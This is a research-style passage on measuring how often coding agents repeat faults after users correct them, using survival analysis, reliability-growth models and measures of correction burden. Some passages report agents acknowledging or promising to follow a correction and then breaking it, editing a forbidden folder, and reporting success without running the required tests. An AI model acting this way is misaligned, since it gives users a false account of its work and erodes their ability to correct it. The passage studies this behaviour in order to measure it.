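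It is less clear how many repeated faults this causes. In the SWE-chat sessions, when a dropped instruction became relevant again, agents violated it in 7 of 24 cases (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) for instructions the summary had kept. The difference could easily be chance. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports a much larger effect in tests built around a policy, with no violations while the policy was in the context and 30% after one compaction. Restoring the policy to one model's summary returned that model's violations to zero. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary sessions because agents often do the right thing without a rule. In SWE-chat, 26 of the 33 violations involved instructions the summary had kept, so better summaries would have prevented only a minority.

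### Old habits and empty acknowledgements

An agent may also follow its usual practice instead of the user's explicit wishes. Tang and colleagues describe agents that added checks for unlikely errors to scripts that developers wanted to keep minimal. Gamage's results may partly reflect the same problem, since models tend to use bullet points but have no tendency to leave out incident numbers.

Sometimes the agent acknowledges the correction and then carries on as before. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 142 cases from real coding sessions in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction. They turned some of these into 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had cleaned up its temporary files, and tested six models. The models passed 32% of the checks without access to the old corrections and 55% with all the users' rules in the context.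 Showing only the relevant rules made almost no difference (54%), so the models weren't failing because they had too many rules to read. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

These results probably overstate how often agents ignore corrections in general, because Zhou and colleagues selected cases partly for being repeated. But according to *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a model can recall a rule without complying with it, so an apology is weak evidence that a correction has worked. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that Yue's agent later admitted violating her instruction and promised not to do it again. Unless the agent saved that promise somewhere, another compaction could erase it too.

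A researcher can test whether an agent remembers a rule by copying a session up to the point just before a violation and asking the agent which rules apply. If it lists the rule but then breaks it when the session continues, a reminder probably won't be enough.

Other corrections fail immediately. Jiang and colleagues gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, another model that knew the right answer gave feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Failure to use clear and accurate feedback accounted for 63% to 100% of the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still hadn't solved after ten rounds, depending on the task and version. The feedback was still in the context, so forgetting can't explain these failures. Some of the problems were very hard, though, and failing to follow a mathematical hint is somewhat different from editing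 a forbidden file.

More recent models also benefit from feedback but don't always use it successfully. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the user's feedback and 70% without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. The librarian's agent had a different weakness. The librarian had to complain about the migration file repeatedly, but the agent restored it each time, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of its immediate response.

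### Faults that carry over to the next session

A re-correction, as defined here, happens within one session, so repeats in later sessions need a separate count. Tang and colleagues looked at consecutive sessions in the same repository. The chance that a session had at least one fault that the developer objected to was 0.519 if the previous session had one, and 0.336 if it did not.

The same kinds of fault also tended to return. For example, among pairs of consecutive sessions that both had faults, badly formed commands were about four times as likely in the second session if they had occurred in the first.

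It is tempting to conclude that agents forget their corrections overnight, but differences between projects could produce the same numbers. Suppose half of all projects are hard, with a fault in 62% of sessions, and half are easy, with a fault in 20%. Suppose also that what happens in one session has no effect on the next. A faulty session is then more likely to come from a hard project, so the chance that the next session is faulty is:

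(0.62² + 0.20²) / (0.62 + 0.20) ≈ 0.52

The same calculation gives 0.34 after a session without a fault. These figures almost exactly match those that Tang and colleagues found, even though only the project carries over between sessions in the example. A developer who complains a lot, or a bug that nobody has fixed, would also connect one session to the next.

Shuffling the order of the sessions within each project and recalculating is one way to separate these explanations. If the gap between the two chances stays the same, stable differences between projects are enough to explain it. If the gap shrinks, something is carrying over from one session to the next. Even then, the figures count any fault, so we can't use them to determine whether the developer had to repeat a particular correction. The comparison by Guo and colleagues is better evidence of that because it used the same later tasks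 with and without an earlier fix.

### Whether saved rules and memory reduce repeats

Many coding agents read an instruction file at the start of every session, and some also have a *memory* that stores notes from past sessions. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the agents had memory switched on, but none saved a fix without being asked. When asked, they wrote a note in 28 of 36 cases.

Those notes reduced recurrence in new sessions from 26.7% to 15.0%. Most of the improvement was on variants of the original task, and almost half of the notes referred to details specific to that task. A user who saves a correction should therefore read the agent's note and make it more general if necessary.

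Saving a rule in a file may also help within a session. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) found that coding agents' compliance declined less over successive turns when rules were in a repository's policy files than when they were in the user's messages. To protect rules from compaction, Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, keep a separate list of rules, and attach it to each summary. The list kept more than 90% of the rules, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The compliance test offered only two answers, so guessing would have scored 50%.

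Results depend heavily on how the software stores and uses a correction. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Mem0, a widely used memory system, raised the share of checks passed from 32% to 42%, a smaller gain than putting all the rules in the context. Their own system, TellOnce, stores the correction, works out when each rule applies and, where possible, checks the agent's work against it. If the work fails, TellOnce blocks the action or asks for a revision. On the 19 tasks, rules with such checks raised the pass rate to 70%.

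Zhou and colleagues also tested whether corrections from one set of tasks carried over to new ones. Simulated users corrected the agents during the first set and then stayed silent. The table shows how often agents using the model GPT-5.6 Sol violated the users' preferences on the new tasks.

| Memory system | Office-style scenarios (ClawArena) | Travel planning (MemoryArena) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 56% |
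| Mem0 | 93% | 48% |
| PGMem | 82% | 16% |
| TellOnce | 39% | 13% |

Saved corrections can reduce repeats, but a 39% violation rate is still high, and a weaker model using TellOnce violated 69% of the preferences on ClawArena. Software could check the librarian's two instructions automatically, by refusing any edit to the migrations folder and holding back a report of success until the log shows a test run. A preference such as "keep the e-mails friendly" needs more judgement, so the librarian would probably still have to repeat it occasionally.

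## How long it takes until a correction holds

Two agents can have the same recurrence rate but need different amounts of checking. Suppose each agent breaks a rule at three of the ten opportunities after the first correction. One breaks it at the first three and then follows it seven times in a row, so its user can probably stop checking. The other breaks it at the second, sixth and tenth, so its user still needs to check.

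*Time to stable compliance* distinguishes these two agents. It is the time from the instruction to the last correction before the agent obeys at *k* opportunities in a row. The researcher chooses *k* in advance. An agent that obeys at its first *k* opportunities has a time of zero. If the session ends before the agent obeys at *k* opportunities in a row, the time is *censored*, meaning we know only that it is longer than the session.

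### Working it out for the sample session

The librarian's agent obeyed instruction A (leave the migration files alone) at turn 9, but broke it again at turn 12. After the correction at turn 13, it obeyed at turns 16 and 20, so with *k* = 2, A is stable from turn 13. That is 12 turns and four opportunities (turns 2, 5, 9 and 12) after the instruction, or about 72 minutes at the session's average of six minutes per turn.

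The librarian last corrected instruction B (run the tests before reporting success) at turn 9. B applied again at turns 11, 15 and 19, and the agent skipped the tests at turns 15 and 19. It never obeyed B twice in a row, so the time for B is censored at turn 20. Because the librarian didn't complain after turn 9, B would appear from the log to have been stable from that turn and to have settled sooner than A.

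Minutes are the best unit for measuring burden, because they show how long the person has to keep checking. Opportunities, meaning occasions when the rule applies, are better for comparing agents. Suppose a user gives a rule at turn 1 that first applies at turn 50. The agent breaks the rule, the user corrects it at turn 51, and the agent obeys from then on. The agent took 50 turns to settle but only one opportunity, and it could hardly have learned faster from the correction.

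### Choosing k

A larger *k* gives more certainty but takes longer to reach. The table is for an agent that still violates a rule one time in five and never improves. It assumes each opportunity is independent of the others.

| k | Chance of obeying at the next k opportunities | Average opportunities until it obeys k in a row | Highest violation rate consistent with k obeyed in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
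| 2 | 0.64 | 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 10 | 45% |
| 14 | 0.04 | 109 | 19% |

The second column is 0.8 raised to the power *k*. With *k* = 2, this unreliable agent passes 64% of the time, so the librarian shouldn't put much trust in the two obeyed opportunities after turn 13. But *k* = 14 is impractical for most sessions. Instruction A applied six times in 20 turns, and at that rate 14 opportunities would take about 47 turns.

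As the third column shows, an agent that never improves will still pass eventually, because it gets a new chance after every violation. Animal researchers have to allow for the same problem. In *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot*, a bird that guessed had a 2% chance of passing any one session of ten trials, so its chance of passing at least once in ten sessions would be about one in five. A measured time to stable compliance is therefore evidence of learning only if it is shorter than an agent with a constant violation rate would need.

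The last column shows how high the violation rate could be if the agent has obeyed every time. With a violation rate *p*, the chance of *n* obeyed opportunities in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper limit with 95% confidence. For large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. If an agent has had 30 opportunities and no violations, its true rate is probably below 10%, and 300 opportunities without a violation would lower the limit to 1%.

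*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for samples larger than 30. The table uses the exact formula because the rule is too crude for small samples. With two opportunities, it would give an upper limit of 150%. The same guidance advises reviewers to check how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects before they believe a report of none. This caution applies to instruction B, where the librarian's silence would count as three obeyed opportunities. The rule also assumes that *n* was fixed in advance. Anyone who searches a long log for a run of 14 obeyed opportunities may well find one, even if the agent is careless.

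Teachers face the same choice when they decide that a pupil has mastered a skill. Ramos (2025), in *MIEBL*, calculates how confident they can be in that decision when teaching people with autism or other developmental disorders in small steps. If a pupil gets five out of five right, the probability that their true success rate is at least 90% is 0.71. Ten out of ten raises it to 0.86. Nine out of ten gives only 0.44, so a pupil who scores 90% on a test that short probably has a true rate below 90%.

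These probabilities depend on what one assumes before the test. Ramos's figures match a common starting assumption that gives extra weight to success rates near 0% and 100%. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, five successes in five trials give a probability of only 0.47. Ramos also assumes that the trials are independent, which is doubtful for agents. Obeying a rule at ten opportunities may be weak evidence that the agent will obey it at the eleventh if compaction has removed the rule in between.

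A larger *k* makes sense when a violation would do more harm. Ramos cites a handbook in which a less than perfect score is acceptable for naming colours but not for looking both ways before crossing a street. A preference about the tone of e-mails might need only *k* = 2. For the migration files, no *k* that fits in one session gives much assurance, so it would be better to combine results from many sessions or have software block the edits.

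### What learning researchers found about passing marks

Psychologists have long used a similar measure called *trials to criterion*, the number of attempts a learner needs to reach a set standard. In much of the research on latent inhibition (how earlier exposure to something slows later learning about it), the standard is five correct responses in a row. *Human latent inhibition* argues that this single number hides which part of the task a person learned slowly. Combining the times for instructions A and B in the librarian's session would likewise hide which instruction took longer to hold.

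Some learners meet a performance standard and then do worse. In *Multiple factors affect discrimination learning performance, but not between-individual variation*, wild birds passed once they had chosen the correct feeder on 80% of 20 consecutive visits. Of the 221 birds that passed, 166 kept up at least 80% over all their later visits, and the other quarter did not. Changing the standard had a fairly small effect on how many birds passed. With the loosest standard, 80% of 10 visits, 221 passed, and with the strictest, 90% of 30 visits, 205 did.

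*Age affects procedural paired-associates learning in the grey mouse lemur* required the lemurs to score 80% in two consecutive sessions of 36 trials. Some passed by luck before their performance had levelled off, so the researchers trained one group further, to 80% over 360 trials. A similar standard, such as getting 80% of 20 attempts right, could also suit agents, because one slip after a long good record wouldn't restart the count. But it would be wrong for a rule the agent must never break.

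Other learners never pass. In *Revisiting Wittgenstein's puzzle*, a study of how people learn categories, 12 of 15 people reached the standard in one group, one of 15 in another, and none in the third. For one comparison, the researchers treated everyone who failed as having passed in the last block of trials. Everyone in the third group was therefore assigned 640 trials, which made the group's average 640 with no variation. This was a cautious way to test whether the groups differed, since it understated the gap, but 640 is much too low as an estimate of how long learning takes.

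### Sessions that end before the agent settles

Users often end a session before the agent has settled, so we have to decide how to count those sessions. Leaving them out makes the agent look faster than it is, because a session is more likely to end first when the agent settles slowly. Treating the end of the session as the moment of settling also gives times that are too short.

Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, measured this bias with simulated patients, about 31% of whom were censored. The true median time was 25. Leaving out the censored patients gave an estimate of 22.1, while the Kaplan-Meier method, which uses them, gave 25.1.

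The *Kaplan-Meier estimate* counts each session for as long as it lasted. At every moment when some session settles, we divide the number that settle by the number still running and unsettled, and subtract the result from 1. Multiplying these fractions together gives the share of sessions that would still be unsettled:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here *d* is the number that settle at each moment up to *t*, and *n* is the number still unsettled just before it.

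For this calculation it is better to time the *k*th obeyed opportunity than the correction that came before it, because at the correction nobody knows yet whether it will hold. For instruction A, that means turn 20 instead of turn 13. Here are six invented sessions, each with one standing instruction:

| Turns since the instruction | What happened | Unsettled sessions just before | Share still unsettled |
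|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Session 1 settled | 6 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 5 | Session 2 settled | 5 | 0.83 × 4/5 = 0.67 |
| 6 | Session 3 ended: the user gave up | 4 | 0.67 |
| 9 | Session 4 settled | 3 | 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44 |
| 12 | Session 5 ended: the task was finished | 2 | 0.44 |
| 18 | Session 6 settled | 1 | 0 |

The two sessions that ended early don't lower the share, but they reduce the number of sessions in later rows, so each later settling lowers the share by more. The median is 9 turns, the first time the share is at or below one half. The median of the four settled sessions alone is 7. The average is 11.3 turns, calculated as the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve, compared with 8.8 for the settled sessions.

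The final drop to zero depends entirely on session 6. In *Survival Analysis Part I* (2003), Clark, Bradburn and colleagues suggest ending such a plot early because so few cases remain at the end that the estimate is very uncertain. Sometimes there is no median to report. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measured how long chatbots stayed consistent over about eight rounds of adversarial pressure. The median was 4.2 rounds for high-risk conversations, but only "7.8+" for low-risk ones, because too few of them had failed when the test stopped.

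*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate how long agents took to make their first "claim", an action that ends the run. It treated runs that reached step 20 without a claim as censored. It also fitted a regression for the chance of a claim at each step, given no earlier claim. The same kind of regression could estimate whether one agent settles faster than another after adjusting for task type.

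### Users who give up

The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that sessions that end early would have settled at the same pace as those that continue. That is reasonable for session 5, where the user had finished the task, but much less so for session 3, where the user gave up. Clark and colleagues describe the same problem in clinical trials, where patients may withdraw because they are getting worse. Standard methods are then invalid, although the bias is small if few patients leave.

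Users often seem to give up in the worst sessions. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 SWE-chat sessions with the lowest success scores. In one of the most common patterns, the user interrupted the agent and ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful.

We can instead treat giving up as a *competing outcome*, an event after which the agent can no longer settle in that session. The *cumulative incidence* is the share of all sessions that have settled by a given time. At each step we take the share of sessions where neither outcome has happened yet, and multiply it by the fraction of running sessions that settle. In the example:

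- Sessions 1 and 2 each add 1/6 to the settled share.
- At turn 6, session 3 adds 1/6 to the abandoned share, which leaves 1/2.
- At turn 9, one of the three running sessions settles, which adds 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.
- Session 5 leaves without either outcome, so session 6 represents the remaining 1/3 when it settles at turn 18.

By turn 18, five sixths have settled and one sixth have been abandoned, whereas the Kaplan-Meier estimate was that all of them would settle. The difference can be large in real data. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of stem-cell transplants in which researchers estimated the five-year chance of relapse at 52% when they treated deaths as censored and 32% when they treated them as a competing outcome.

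The Kaplan-Meier figure can show how fast agents would settle if nobody gave up, but only if giving up is unrelated to how soon the agent would have settled. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that the data can't test this assumption. Cumulative incidence doesn't need it, because it describes only what happened. It should appear next to the share abandoned, since an agent might rarely settle only because its users leave so quickly.

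A log doesn't always show why someone stopped. If session 5 was also abandoned, the settled share falls from five sixths to two thirds. When the reason is unclear, a researcher could calculate both figures and report the range.

Tests with simulated users can avoid the ambiguity by setting the user's patience in advance. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), a conversation ends when the simulated user's patience runs out. Half the conversations with the best models had ended by about turn 15, compared with about turn 10 for the other models. Real users' patience varies, so these numbers are more useful for ranking models than for predicting when people will leave.

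### Faults that come back

Some agents comply for a while and then break the rule again. Time to stable compliance misses these relapses because it stops at the first run of *k* obeyed opportunities. The *mean cumulative count* includes them, since it is the average number of corrections per session up to a given time, counting repeats. Medical researchers use it for recurring illnesses. In *Cumulative burden of 144 conditions, critical care hospitalisation and premature mortality*, for example, a count of 5 by age 60 means five events per 100 people, and one person may have had several of them.

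To calculate the average cumulative number of corrections per session, we divide the number of corrections at each turn by the number of sessions still running, then add up the results. Suppose ten sessions receive a total of 20 corrections over their first ten turns. Five end there, and the other five run for another ten turns and receive five more corrections. The cumulative average is 20/10 = 2 at turn 10 and 2 + 5/5 = 3 at turn 20. Dividing all 25 corrections by ten sessions would give 2.5, which understates how often the remaining sessions were corrected in the second half.

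A plot of the agent's total corrections over time shows whether it is improving. The manual for reliability, a software package for engineers, explains how to read the same curve for machine repairs. If the curve flattens, repairs are getting rarer and the machine is improving. A straight line means no change, and a steepening curve means the machine is getting worse.

The librarian made four corrections in the first ten turns and one in the next ten, so the curve of corrections flattens, but the agent's violations barely fell, from four to three. The curve can also flatten because the later work gives the agent fewer chances to break the rules, so it helps to plot corrections against those chances as well as against turns.

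A user who abandons a session makes no more corrections. If we count abandoned sessions as having no corrections from then on, an agent that drives people away will have a flatter curve. If we treat them as censored, we are estimating what would have happened if those users had stayed. Either way, the curve is hard to interpret without the share of sessions abandoned.

### Comparison with reliability growth

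Engineers fit similar curves when they test new equipment, find out why it failed, and fix the design. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes how this began in 1964, when Duane plotted the failures of aircraft accessories against total testing time. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay roughly on a straight line. The standard model today gives the failure rate after testing time *T* as:

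λ(T) = μβT^(β − 1)

μ sets the overall scale and β sets the direction. The equipment is improving if β is below 1, unchanged if β is 1, and getting worse if β is above 1. The expected total number of failures is μT^β. If an agent received four corrections in the first ten turns, the model would predict 5.7 by turn 20 with β = 0.5, eight with β = 1, and 11.3 with β = 1.5.

The model assumes that only the design changes between tests. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair in the cold and then test in the heat. It may fail more often in the heat even though it has fewer defects. Similarly, an agent that moves from writing help pages to changing a database during a session could need more corrections even though it still follows every earlier rule.

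The standard model also treats improvement as gradual, but repairs happen in steps. A second model suits corrections better. It gives each type of failure its own rate, and each repair lowers that rate by an estimated percentage. For an agent, breaking a given standing instruction would be a type of failure, and each correction would be a repair. Common failures tend to appear and get fixed first, so the early gains are usually the largest. An agent's curve may flatten for the same reason, while rules that seldom apply are still untested.

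### What agent studies have measured

None of the agent studies here measures time to stable compliance, but several measure something close. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), software checked a model's answers to medical questions against requirements such as a word limit, and sent back any that failed. On the test questions, 64% of answers complied at the first attempt, and all did within five. Each attempt revised the same answer, so the number of attempts doesn't show whether the model would have kept to the word limit on the next question.

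*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined one further turn, in which a user asked agents to double-check their answers. When the first answer followed the rules, the second generally did too, in 80% to 100% of cases. Answers that broke the rules often improved. With GLM, however, answers that followed the rules tended to get worse, and violations tended to persist. Two turns correspond to a very small *k*, so the study can't show whether the improvements lasted.

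Another approach is to vary the number of corrections and measure later failures. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) did this with personal agents that had saved a user's claim in their notes and later relied on it when they shouldn't have. Two turns spent editing the notes lowered later failures from 35.3% to 29.9% with one agent and from 36.5% to 30.9% with another. Two turns of taking the claim back in conversation lowered them less, from 36.3% to 33.6% for the first agent on tasks in the same domain. The number of turns until a correction holds would therefore depend on how the person makes it. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, measured how well corrections held on later tasks but not how long that took.

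Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*. They took 185 tasks that an agent had failed and gave it each task three more times, with up to two attempts each time. An agent that simply retried solved 42 tasks the first time and 18 of those (43%) all three times. An agent using their method, which trains a small addition to the model's weights after each failure, solved 52 the first time and 35 of those (67%) all three times.

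No person corrected these agents, and they repeated identical tasks, which is easier than applying a rule to new work. The retrying agent is still a useful baseline for how often a fix can appear to hold without any learning. It kept no lesson from one encounter to the next, yet 43% of its fixes appeared to hold for three encounters. The new method's advantage varied by type of work. On research questions, 71% of its fixes lasted through the third encounter, compared with 32% for retrying. On command-line tasks, the figures were 54% and 50%.

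## What each correction costs in time and mental effort

A count of corrections doesn't show that some take much longer than others. The librarian's five corrections took 20 minutes. If the three about migration files took five minutes each, the two about tests averaged two and a half. "Run the tests" is quick to write and easy to check, but correcting an edited migration file takes more thought because the librarian may need to work out, for example, whether the change has already reached the database.

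### The steps of one correction

The five minutes at turn 13 might break down like this:

| Step | What the librarian does | Time | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the fault | Spots a migration file in the list of changes | 30 s | Observation |
| Work out what happened | Opens the file and finds out whether the change has run | 2 min | Screen recording |
| Write the correction | Types the message | 30 s | Screen recording |
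| Wait | Lets the agent restore the file | 30 s | Log |
| Check the result | Compares the file with the original | 1.5 min | Screen recording |
| Return to other work | Finds their place in the catalogue | Not counted | Recording of the other work |

The wait is the only one of these steps with a clear start and end in the log. The first three steps appear as a single three-minute gap between the agent's last action and the next message, and a break for a phone call would look the same. The librarian does the checking in the gap before turn 14, while also thinking about the weekly list. Neither the log nor the recording shows how hard the librarian was concentrating, so measuring mental effort requires a questionnaire.

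Typing is a small part of the time and effort a correction takes, as it was of interaction effort in robotics. Checking can take longer than expected because a repair may break something else, so a careful user has to check more than the fault they complained about. In tests where requirements changed as the work went on, *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that 20.9% of successful repairs still left another stated requirement unmet. It also found that 11.4% of the requirements that had already passed a check failed a later one.

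### Timing people from logs, and watching them

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) measured effort from the gaps in a log. Twenty students, all regular users of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, a coding agent none of them had used. They fixed bugs, added features, or researched a question on the web and analysed what they found. They solved 60% of the tasks with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot.

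For the agent, user effort was the total time between the agent's last action before each user message and its first action afterwards. For Copilot, it was the full time from start to finish. Correct solutions took 12.5 minutes of the user's time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. Including the agent's working time raises its total to 27.9 minutes.

The agent halved people's effort if they were free to do something else during the 15.4 minutes it was working, but it saved them nothing if they watched throughout. One participant complained of "just kind of sitting there".

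Watching the agent work seems to be common, at least among new users. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 Microsoft developers who used the agent in Cursor, a code editor, on 33 real issues in projects they had contributed to. The developers sent 269 prompts and followed the agent's work live after 84% of them, although they could have done something else. When the agent changed code, they read the changes line by line 67% of the time. They tested or debugged by hand in 21 of the 33 issues.

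In 52% of the prompts that asked for code, developers wanted the agent to refine something it had already written. They stopped the agent early in only 11% of prompts, so a count of interruptions would miss most of the correction work. Kumar and colleagues didn't analyse how long each activity took, because they had asked the developers to think aloud, which slows people down.

There is less evidence from outside programming. *CowPilot* (Huq et al., 2025) let people pause an agent that was using ordinary websites, reject its next step, or take a step themselves. Together, the person and agent completed 95% of the tasks, with the person taking 15.2% of the steps. The person's share of the time was probably much higher, because they also had to read the agent's proposed steps before deciding whether to let them through.

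*Transmission representation of the Josephson free energy beyond the short-junction limit* (2026) describes a project in which a physicist wrote about 2,900 prompts between February and October 2026 to agents that did derivations, wrote code and drafted text. Most of the prompts set directions, judged the physics or corrected errors. The physicist reviewed the results on a separate website, so the agents' logs would not show how long the reading took.

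### Rating mental effort with NASA-TLX

The usual questionnaire for mental effort is the *NASA Task Load Index*, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988 after research at NASA on pilots and other operators. After a task, the person rates it on six scales from 0 to 100. In the original version, the person then goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight. Here are some invented answers from the librarian:

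| Scale | Question | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking did it take? | 60 | 4 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity did it take? | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed was the pace? | 40 | 2 |
| Performance | How successful were you? (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 | 1 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 50 | 3 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged were you? | 85 | 5 |

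The weighted score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, which gives 62. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take a plain average, known as *Raw TLX*, which gives 45. Hart reviewed the evidence twenty years later and found that Raw TLX was sometimes more sensitive than the weighted score, sometimes less, and sometimes about the same. Either is usable, but the same experience may score 45 in one study and 62 in another because they used different methods.

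For agent work, it makes sense to report all six ratings, because the average can hide a high one. Physical demand is close to zero for anyone at a desk, which lowers the plain average, so a person can rate frustration at 85 and still have a middling average.

The answers also come from memory, usually after the whole task, so they don't show which correction caused the frustration. Asking after each correction would help, but it would add another interruption. People use the scales differently, so it is safer to compare one person's ratings of two agents than ratings from two people. The performance rating also depends on what the person knows, and the librarian would probably rate the session lower if they knew about the two untested features.

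Chen and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the agent took less mental effort than Copilot. The median answer was 4, or "agree". But 55% of participants also said they understood Copilot's output better, so some of the saved effort may have been effort people should have spent understanding the code.

### Felt speed and measured speed

People's own estimates of how much time an agent saves them can be badly wrong. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

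Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, separating activities such as prompting, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of the time, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task, and waiting took 4%.

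The developers mostly reported the measured task times themselves, and the researchers could compare these reports with the recordings. So the developers seem to have reported how long a task took reasonably well, but misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI. To measure correction burden, it is therefore better to ask "How many minutes did that take?" than "How much time did the agent save you?"

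A second trial, which began in August 2025, did not find this slowdown. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR believes the true gain was larger, because between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Some also struggled to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent was working, and anyone timing corrections will have the same difficulty.

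Other estimates from 2026 are much higher but rest on weaker evidence. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Another METR (2026) analysis, of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff, estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks in those transcripts. That estimate relied on a language model's guesses of how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR treats it as a soft upper bound.

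The more recent *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) had no group work without AI. Participants had eight hours of active human time to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6. This design would also suit a comparison of correction burden, because everyone does the same task and the time limit covers the person's time, not the agent's.

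### Getting back to interrupted work

The last step of a correction is returning to the original task after the conversation with the agent ends. Psychologists call the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the original task the *resumption lag*. It usually lasts seconds in simple laboratory tasks, but longer in programming. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded programming sessions and found that programmers seldom resumed editing within a minute of coming back.

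Articles about interruptions often cite a much larger figure of about 25 minutes to return to an interrupted task. Adding that to each correction would greatly exaggerate its cost, because people spend most of that time on other work. The figure comes from *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, González and Harris, 2005), which observed 24 office workers, and it covers only tasks resumed on the same day. The workers typically worked on two other tasks before returning to the interrupted one.

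Suppose a person works on something else for an hour while an agent runs. One agent needs ten corrections of one minute each, evenly spread, and another needs a single correction of 15 minutes. The total cost depends on how long the person takes to resume their own work each time:

| Time to resume | Ten one-minute corrections | One 15-minute correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 min | 15 min |
| 33 seconds | 15.6 min | 15.6 min |
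| 1 minute | 20 min | 16 min |
| 2 minutes | 30 min | 17 min |

If resuming work takes more than about 33 seconds, the ten short corrections take more total time than the long one. If it takes two minutes, the short corrections leave 30 minutes for the person's own work, in three-minute pieces, while the long correction leaves 43 minutes, possibly in one or two pieces. Someone writing a difficult letter might get nothing done in the hour with ten short corrections but finish it in the hour with one long correction.

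The table uses the same resumption time for every correction, but in laboratory experiments, people tend to take longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions. If the person needed one minute to resume after a short correction and five after the long one, both agents would take up 20 minutes of their time. Someone who watches the agent the whole time has no other work to resume, but spends the full hour on supervision.

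Measuring only time can also miss the added mental effort entirely. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people answer e-mails with and without interruptions. People finished faster when they were interrupted, and their work was just as good, but they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. They had apparently compensated by working harder, which they might not be able to keep up all day.

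### Corrections that undo finished work

At turn 3, the librarian's correction undid a single edit. At turn 14, the librarian replaced e-mails to readers with a weekly list, which made much of the work since turn 8 useless. The agent wasn't at fault, because the librarian had changed their mind, but the example shows why the time and effort a message adds depend on how much work has already been done.

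*Requirements After the First Edit* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), summarised in *The 2× Rework Tax*, measured how many of an agent's lines disappear after a user adds a requirement partway through the work. The researchers replayed the agents' edits in 3,553 SWE-chat sessions to reconstruct the files as they were when the requirement arrived. They then counted how many of the agent's lines disappeared in the next five edits, and compared this with similar points in the same session where no new requirement had arrived.

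After a late requirement, an average of 57.5 lines disappeared, compared with 29.4 at the other points (ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). Of the lines that disappeared, 74% had survived at least three earlier edits, so the user may already have read and accepted some of them.

The exact ratio is uncertain. The method can count moved or reformatted code as deleted, and in a check of individual lines, only 40% of its flags were correct. Choosing the comparison points more strictly lowered the ratio to 1.66, with an interval that just included 1, which would mean no difference.

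The same researchers then varied the timing directly, using 25 tasks and two agents. When they held back a constraint until the second round, the agents changed 9.3 lines in that round, compared with 0.1 when they knew the constraint from the start. But for one of the agents, the total number of lines changed over both rounds was lower with the delay. Stating everything at the start therefore makes later rework less likely, but doesn't always reduce the total number of changes.

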